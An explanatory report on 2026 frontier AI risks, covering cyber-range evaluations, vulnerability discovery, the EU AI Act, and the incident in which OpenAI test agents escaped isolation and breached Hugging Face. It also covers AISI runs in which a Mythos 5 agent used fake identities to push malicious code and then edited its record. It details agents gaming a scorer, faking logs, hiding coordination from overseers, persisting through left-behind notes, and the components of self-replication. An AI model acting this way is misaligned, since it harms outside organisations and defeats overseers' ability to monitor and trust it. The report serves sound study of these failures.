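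AISI's shorter tests are becoming too easy. The institute measures a task's length by the time an expert would need to complete it, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests can no longer measure the limit of its ability.

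### What the range leaves out

The simulated network has no security staff watching for intruders and none of the defensive software that companies often install. The exercise doesn't penalize a model for setting off an alarm, but in a real company one careless step might lead someone to disconnect the machine. The exercise also starts with the attacker already inside the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it is inside, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

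Its second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a site with *operational technology*, the systems that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

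Cooling Tower is a different network, but it is also undefended. In July 2026, AISI reported that its ranges still lacked active defenders and penalties for triggering alerts. It is developing versions with active defences. Until it publishes results from them, the two ranges provide good evidence that models can sustain a long attack, but very little evidence about whether defenders would stop it.

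### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI sets cyber thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues reproduce its definitions. A model reaches "High" if it removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal.

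OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. It released Astra more widely than Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Completing The Last Ones would not show whether a model meets either definition, because both refer to protected targets and the range has no active defences. The second route to High does not mention protection, so evidence from real software, such as the flaws that Mythos Preview found, is more relevant to it. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm using the range as a proxy for attack ability, but warn that it does not directly measure the success of real cybercrime.

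### Attacks outside the tests

Some attackers used AI before any model could complete a range. In November 2025, five months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that had used Claude Code, its publicly available programming assistant. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations around the world and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important decisions.

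That percentage describes the division of labour, and a high figure does not mean that the attacks were unusually effective. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. The estimate is the company's own. Still, the campaign shows that a model can be useful to an attacker well before it can complete an intrusion alone. The harm required malicious people, and it did not require a fault in the coding assistant, whose ordinary skills were what the attackers wanted. (Agents that attack without anyone asking them to are a separate problem.)

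In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, Cyprus Mail reports. It added that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out. The same report mentions a cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry, but investigators had not yet established its cause.

Investigators can find it hard to tell from a damaged network whether an attacker used AI, since the attacker may have run the model elsewhere. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the attackers had used its product. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves the developer no record of what it did. A lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks using AI are rare.

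### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. AISI used several frontier models to examine a test version of its research platform, then fixed a flaw they found that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

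Repairs elsewhere were slower. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many of these projects depend on volunteers to maintain them. The model flagged 6,202 flaws across the scanned projects as serious.

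Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then checked 1,752 of the flagged flaws. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were both real and serious. If the rest follow the same pattern, the 6,202 flagged flaws include nearly 3,900 serious ones.

Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them, or 14 per cent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a lower repair rate for the same date: 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 per cent. Its total appears to include less serious flaws, so the two rates need not conflict.

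Schneier on Security finds the small number of repairs strange and says there is "something fishy about the data". It also objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it while withholding details. Publishing a flaw before its repair would help attackers, so researchers by convention give developers about 90 days to fix it first, and the May figures came only six and a half weeks after the announcement. But withholding the details also meant that outsiders could not yet check most of the claims, including how serious the flaws were.

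Anthropic attributes the low count partly to timing and partly to repairs that developers make without announcing them. It also concedes that too few people are available to do the work, and some maintainers asked it to slow down its reports. The company says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, but 455 of the 530 are still open, so that average can hardly include the slowest cases.

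Companies can repair vulnerabilities faster in their own code because they do not have to persuade a volunteer to read a report first. Anthropic says customers of Claude Security, its scanning product, used Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Some Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to write repairs. Someone still has to check that a repair works and does not break anything else, and users remain exposed until they install it.

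IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that finding flaws faster could create risk across many systems at once if repairs cannot keep pace. Suppose maintainers can repair 50 serious flaws a month and researchers used to report 40. If a new model raises the reports to 200, the backlog grows by 150 a month. Attackers with a similar model can independently find flaws in that backlog. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview would understand the danger better, but the danger would last until repairs caught up.

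A restricted release therefore delays wider access, and the length of the delay depends on other developers. In June, Anthropic expected many of them to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and GPT-5.5 had already completed the same cyber range. Models with downloadable weights are further behind, but AISI found in July that their lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. AISI cautioned that the smaller lag does not show whether these models will match the latest jump in ability. If they do, no company will be able to control who uses them.

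## Agents acting outside their task: the Hugging Face breach and self-replication tests

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that stores models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software and had given each agent its own practice target, but nobody had asked the agents to break into Hugging Face. The harm did not require a malicious user, and it did not come from any product's intended use.

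### The task OpenAI set

The test was ExploitGym, which Anthropic had also used on Mythos Preview. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, some for days. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

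About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the breach ran on a research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. The public can use GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters on.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents given such tasks kept looking for another way to get a passing score. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but some got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service they all shared.

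Agents also used the service as a message board. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents acted as coordinators, one of which sent hundreds of assignments to others. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

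### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They held back from submitting it because they inferred from the research paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had used the wrong method. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to deceive the scorer and searched Hugging Face for records of other tests that might show how it worked.

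OpenAI had not included that check. An agent could have received full marks just by submitting the flag, so it did not need the breach even to cheat.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that information about the scorer mattered more, because many agents had already decided that their tasks had no solution. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Most agents gave both reasons, so the two accounts are compatible. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

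OpenAI gave the investigators the reasoning that the models wrote out before acting. In it, agents stated many times that the attack was outside their assigned task. One agent acknowledged this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, saying it would manipulate a real person. Such restraint was rare. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so.

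These findings depend partly on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators left much of the reading to it because they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

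### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour before. During training in May, agents left each other notes asking for missing files, and some used Hugging Face login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. By 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were again using a message board. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and the next day staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

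Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. The company did not know whose agent it was, and had already informed the police. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, when it was following up a new alert.

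Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of agents communicating with each other.

Nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face from the purpose of the test. The agents' earlier behaviour was a much better guide, and OpenAI had more than six weeks of it. OpenAI also applied the strictest release condition, keeping the research model inside the company, but the harm still reached outsiders.

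### The 122 test runs in Britain

Less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, AISI had an incident in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
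|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

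Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs, or about a fifth, but the runs were not independent, so that fraction is not a reliable estimate of how often it does this. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity.

The test conditions also made such actions much easier than usual. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not have to escape from anything. It also switched off the developers' filters and did not tell the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. The results therefore cannot show how often the models would behave this way for an ordinary customer.

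The conditions don't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs agents acted this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is also unsure when, or whether, the agents treated the people they contacted as real. If an agent treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise, its deception is weaker evidence of how the model would treat people elsewhere, though the risk to the maintainer was the same.

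### Capability, tendency and opportunity

Both incidents required the agents to have three things: the *capability* to break into systems or deceive people, a *tendency* (often called a propensity) to do so when their task did not call for it, and an *opportunity*. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview on cyber ranges measured only capability, because the tester told the model to attack and gave it a target.

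The overall share of agents that attacked Hugging Face understates how readily agents joined in when they had the opportunity. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and about 700 attacked, which is a few per cent at most, but most agents never used the message board. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. This higher rate does not apply to the model in general, because agents usually found the board while they were already looking for ways to cheat.

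Circumstances can also change an agent's tendency to attack systems outside its task. After the incident, OpenAI wrote a test to measure how often agents working on ExploitGym do this. When it gave the agents the instructions and software from its commercial products, they attacked such systems up to 100 times less often, although the underlying model was just as capable of hacking. OpenAI reported these results itself and calls the experiments preliminary. It could have run a similar test before July.

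OpenAI traces part of the tendency to training, where rewarding a behaviour makes it more likely in future. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that, over one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no reason to access, although nobody at OpenAI had intended to teach them this.

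METR wants independent investigators to study such causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The July investigation covered neither question.

### Can a model copy itself?

*Autonomous replication* means that an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. Researchers study it because a system with copies in many places would be hard to shut down. A malicious person could start the process, but the harm could also occur without one.

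AISI divides the ability to self-replicate into four parts. The system has to obtain resources, such as money and computing power. It also has to get its own weights, which developers normally guard. It then has to install and start the copy on new computers, and keep it running when someone tries to remove it or payment for the computers is due. AISI's set of tests, RepliBench, covers these four parts with 86 tasks in 20 families.

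In one round with seven models, the best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. AISI found that it reached that standard on 9 families when given the hardest versions of the tasks. A model can meet the standard by succeeding in only 7 per cent of its attempts, which gives it a slightly better than even chance of at least one success in ten. That success rate may be enough if failure has no consequences, but not if the first failed attempt leads a cloud company to close the account.

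The models did well on tasks with clear steps, such as renting a computer through a company's website or making a cryptocurrency payment, but none could do everything that replication requires.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* dates the rise from 2023 to mid-2025 and notes that the tests were simplified. AISI judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources. It also said there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

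Keeping copies running matters as much as making them. Suppose 100 copies are running, and each starts an average of 0.8 new ones before someone shuts it down. The next generation has 80 copies, the one after that has 64, and eventually none are left. If each starts 1.2 instead, there will be about 620 copies after ten generations. The copies could go from dying out to spreading if the model improved a little or if people took slightly longer to remove them.

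The mid-2025 results are older than the models in both July incidents. The Hugging Face breach adds some evidence about the separate parts of self-replication, because the agents gained a new computing resource in real conditions. They took control of a computer that a customer was renting from a cloud company and used it as a base for the attack. A large model would need far more powerful hardware to run a copy of itself.

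The agents' work also outlasted individual agents without any agent copying itself. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another that could run for longer. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. Stopping an agent may therefore not be enough if other agents can find its notes and stolen passwords.

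### Are these just badly designed tests?

According to the investigators' report, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which wrote a month earlier, in late July, that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some people think that these incidents reveal more about careless testing than about AI. Hugging Face detected the attack and went to the police before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. This is hard to reconcile with a more cynical theory, mentioned by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products.

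A more convincing argument is that people's decisions made the incidents possible, even if we accept everything the agents wrote. OpenAI rewarded cheating in training, set tasks that had no solution, turned off the filters and connected thousands of agents to one insecure service. It restarted the tests two days after finding that someone had taken over that service. AISI gave its agents open internet access and no rules for using it. Better decisions at one or two of these points might have prevented the harm. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The blogger Willison (2026) likewise attributes the British incident to AISI, writing that it "accidentally attacked other companies". On this view, the incidents call for better security and tests, and asking what the agents wanted adds nothing.

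This argument explains very well how the incidents became possible, but it explains some of the agents' behavior less well. Agents at OpenAI often helped other agents with no benefit to their own task. One that could have kept running for a long time agreed to stop early so that the others could learn about the scorer, reasoning that it had probably already spoiled its own chances. A drive to complete the assigned task doesn't explain this, but OpenAI's training in teamwork might. The company believes that agents extended what they had learned in that training to channels it had never approved.

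If that is right, bad design helped to create a tendency that the model will also have in other tests and products. Better-designed tests would remove an opportunity to act on the tendency but not the tendency itself. The remaining disagreement is about how strong it is elsewhere. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that it is much weaker in the company's products, but the risk also depends on how much people use them. If agents attacked outside systems in 1 in 10 difficult tasks under test conditions and 1 in 1,000 in a product, a million such tasks in the product would still produce 1,000 attacks.

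### How much depends on what an agent wants

Much of the risk does not depend on whether an agent has goals of its own. Hugging Face had to shut out the agents and replace its stolen credentials regardless of what had prompted them to break in. Its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but the company still had to respond to the breach. A person could also tell a model to copy itself or break into a company, and the model's own tendencies would then matter only if they led it to refuse.

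People can study what an agent will do next without deciding whether it has desires, though that question seems to matter more when nobody ordered its actions and people want to predict its behavior. They can test whether it hides its actions, whether it looks for another way to act when someone blocks the first, and whether it tries to prevent a shutdown. An agent could do any of these things because they help with its task, even if it has no wish to survive.

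The evidence from July on these points is mixed. OpenAI's agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked entries. All the faked entries the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, though the investigators could have missed subtler cases. When Hugging Face cut off their access, at least one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. The agent in the British tests, by contrast, considered continuing under a new identity after the public challenge.

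Good security will remove most of the risk if agents use only the routes that people leave open. If agents also find new routes, security will work only while the defences are better than the agents. OpenAI rebuilt its shared service on 6 July and closed the routes it knew about. It restarted the tests the next day, and by the early hours of 8 July agents were back on the internet.

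## The EU AI Act: from intended purpose to systemic risk

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law to regulate AI systems according to their intended purpose. The provider of a program that ranked job applicants would have to meet strict safety requirements, while the provider of one that recommended songs would not, even if both programs used the same technique. The proposal became the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. By then lawmakers had added rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest of these rules apply based on what a model can do, whatever its provider sells it for.

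### Why the Commission started from purpose

The Commission took its approach from product safety law. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer has to follow one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams.

The 2021 proposal defined intended purpose as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Its list of high-risk purposes included ranking job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and identifying people at a distance. The provider of a system with one of these purposes would have to manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data and make it accurate enough for its purpose. Testing would not have to go "beyond what is necessary to achieve that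 purpose".

Testing a system only for its intended purpose suits face-matching software, but a test of how well a coding assistant repairs software may never reveal that it can also break into a network.

Boine and Rolnick argue that the Commission was thinking of simple statistical tools. The few concrete harms in its 2020 policy paper included bias in software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and racial bias in face recognition. But OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no single purpose, ten months before the Commission published its proposal.

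The provider of such a model could not have met the high-risk requirements. One of them required training data to suit the people on whom customers would use the system. A company that sells exam-marking software to Portuguese schools can collect Portuguese exam papers, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to mark exams, or in which country, and can't collect data for every possible use.

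To take on the duties instead, the school would have needed information about the model that only the developer had, and would probably have had to train the model further. Boine and Rolnick doubted that schools and local authorities could do this.

### Two years of drafts

The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, tried three solutions. It first proposed, in November 2021, treating general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so their providers would have no duties under the law. A customer who used one for a high-risk purpose would take on the duties instead.

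In May 2022 the Council reversed this and put most of the high-risk duties on the provider, unless the provider's instructions excluded every high-risk use. Providers could have avoided the duties by adding a sentence to their terms. In November 2022 the Council put off the decision, leaving the details to later legislation.

According to Boine and Rolnick, OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that its popularity surprised EU legislators. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring developers of broadly trained models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing and achieve "appropriate levels" of predictability. Boine and Rolnick objected that nobody knew how to make such a model predictable. Still, the Parliament's version gave developers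 duties that did not depend on how customers would use the model. The final law kept that principle but reserved the main safety duties for the most capable models.

### What the final Act regulates

Article 3(12) of the Act keeps the 2021 definition of intended purpose, and the categories of prohibited practices and high-risk systems still depend largely on use. Article 5 prohibits practices such as building a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, as Clearview AI did. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education and law enforcement.

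The newer rules apply to general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other products. Every provider of such a model must document it and have a copyright policy.

Providers have further duties if their model presents a *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. A model that let thousands of unskilled people break into computer networks might well meet this definition, but a chatbot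 that misquotes one company's fares would not.

These categories do not exactly match the distinction between general capability and intended applications. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, gives examples of systemic risk, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes in full. The examples include weapons development, cyber attacks and self-replication, but also bias, disinformation and harm to privacy. Bias fits the definition of systemic risk awkwardly, because the definition covers risks specific to high-impact capabilities and weak models can be biased too. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own.

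### The line at 10²⁵ operations

Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Engineers estimate this number by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

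A regulator can apply this test before anyone has measured what the model can do, but training compute is only a rough guide to ability. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the threshold ignores the computing power a model uses after training. A developer can often get better results from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it first has to notice that the model is unusually capable.

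### Four risks that developers must assess

The Act does not explain in detail how a developer should assess systemic risks, so the Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Meta had not as of January 2026, and would have to show compliance another way.

The Code names four risks that every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class has to assess:

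- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, so the list is a minimum. It does not name bias, privacy or job losses.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the assessment requires developers to make a serious effort at elicitation, including testing the model with tools and as part of an agent. They also have to model how harm could occur, use independent evaluators and allow a margin for what they don't know. If a risk is unacceptable, they have to restrict the model or withhold it.

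Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to set its criteria in advance. This should make it harder to loosen them when a finished model turns out to be dangerous, though a company can still choose lenient criteria from the start.

### ESM3: a protein model outside the class

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user enters what they know about a protein, such as part of its sequence, its shape or its function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, but the two larger ones are available only through the developer's online service, which has safety filters.

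ESM3 is a dual-use tool. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call this judgement subjective and did not test it. They also cite other researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add to the risk in practice.

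The developer of ESM3 must assess and reduce this risk under the Act only if the model is both general-purpose and in the systemic-risk class. ESM3 can do several tasks, but all concern proteins, and the Act does not settle whether generality within one field is enough. Recital 98 supports counting ESM3 as general-purpose, because it treats models with at least a billion weights and large-scale training as general, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion weights. Recital 99 suggests the opposite, since its examples are models that handle text, sound, images or video.

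Under the Commission's guidelines, ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. They treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ calculations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission argues that a model with language can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output confers such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

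If ESM3 isn't general-purpose, the Commission can't consider whether it presents a systemic risk, even though the case for systemic risk is stronger than the case that the model is general-purpose. The Act's criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. Bengio's 2025 International AI Safety Report, by contrast, counted AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose.

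Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, or drop the language criterion from its guidelines. Lawmakers could also amend the Act to cover dangerous models that are not general-purpose, but this would take longer.

Even without the language criterion, the guidelines might not cover the version of ESM3 that anyone can download, which is the smallest. Qureshi and colleagues estimate that training it took about 10²⁴ calculations, ten times the figure in the guidelines, but that looks too high. By the usual estimate, a model with 1.4 billion weights needs about 6.5 × 10²¹ calculations for one pass through ESM3's 771 billion training tokens, so reaching their total would take about 165 passes. The largest version, with 98 billion weights, would need only two or three, so the estimate probably belongs to that version. If so, the downloadable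 version is well below 10²³, and the Commission could cover it only by treating that figure as a rough indication, which is how the guidelines describe it.

### Agents with no settled purpose

Suppose a company buys an agent that its provider describes as an office assistant. A manager tells it to read 200 job applications and pick ten people to interview. Selecting applicants is on the Act's high-risk list, but the provider never mentioned recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the provider's description determines if the agent is high-risk or whether authorities can look at how people use it.

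In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials also show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, if a provider's brochure showed its system sorting a recruitment inbox, the system would still count as high-risk even if the terms of service forbade recruitment uses. The guidelines would close most of the loophole in the Council's 2022 draft.

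An exclusion can still free the provider from having to help customers comply. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. The original provider must normally supply technical documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. In that case, the customer could lack the information needed to fulfil its new duties.

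High-risk requirements may fit an agent badly even when its purpose is clear. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to run a small vending machine in the company's office at a profit. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. An improved version did much better in that office, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices and gave away a games console.

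The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but many decisions in running a shop have no single right answer to measure accuracy against. A tester could measure profit instead, but a good result in one office is evidently a poor predictor of the result in another.

If the agent runs on a model in the systemic-risk class, the model's developer has duties too. Under the Code, developers should consider whether a model might collude with other AI systems, which is relevant to the agents that attacked Hugging Face together. But the developer can't test every combination of tools and workplaces in which customers will use the model.

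### Models that never leave the company

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The Act mainly covers companies that put a system or model on the EU market, or whose systems produce output used in the EU. A model that stays inside an American company may seem to meet neither condition.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) uses the breach to argue that companies cannot rely on this. Ansari cites a legal analysis that found only narrow exceptions for AI systems companies use internally, but adds that it remains unclear how the duties would work in practice.

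According to Recital 97, the duties on models do not apply when a provider uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to check its own expense claims would probably qualify, but one that relies on such a model to build its next public chatbot might not.

The exception is hardest to apply when a safety test goes wrong. A company would expect the test to stay internal, so it might conclude that it had no duties. If the model then broke into someone else's computers, that conclusion would look mistaken, but a risk assessment would have been useful only before the test.

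### The ban on sexualised images

The rules on models moved the Act away from intended purpose, but in 2026 lawmakers also added to its list of prohibited practices. In the winter of 2025–26, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to ban "nudifier" apps and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

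The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The two new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The order of events suggests that the Grok episode contributed to the ban, but does not prove it, because the "nudify" apps had already given lawmakers a reason to act.

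A law based on intended purpose could easily cover a "nudify" app, but the provider of a general chatbot such as Grok can say that it never intended the chatbot to make such images. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the ban as covering AI systems that generate intimate material without consent, which refers to what a system produces rather than how its provider markets it. If authorities apply the ban this way, it could cover chatbots as well as apps.

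The rules on systemic risk would have been a poor substitute for a ban on applications that make fake nude images of real people. An image model can make such an image from a photograph without matching the most advanced models in any capability, so its developer may have no duty to assess that risk. A ban on the application also applies to the company that builds the app, even if another company developed the model.

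### What authorities can enforce now

The Act's parts take effect at different times, and the Omnibus has changed some of the dates.

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Original date, if changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | |
| Bans on sexualised images without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | |
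| High-risk duties, listed uses | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The Commission can now demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office more power over some products built on general-purpose models and over AI systems inside very large online platforms, according to a Commission statement in 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*.

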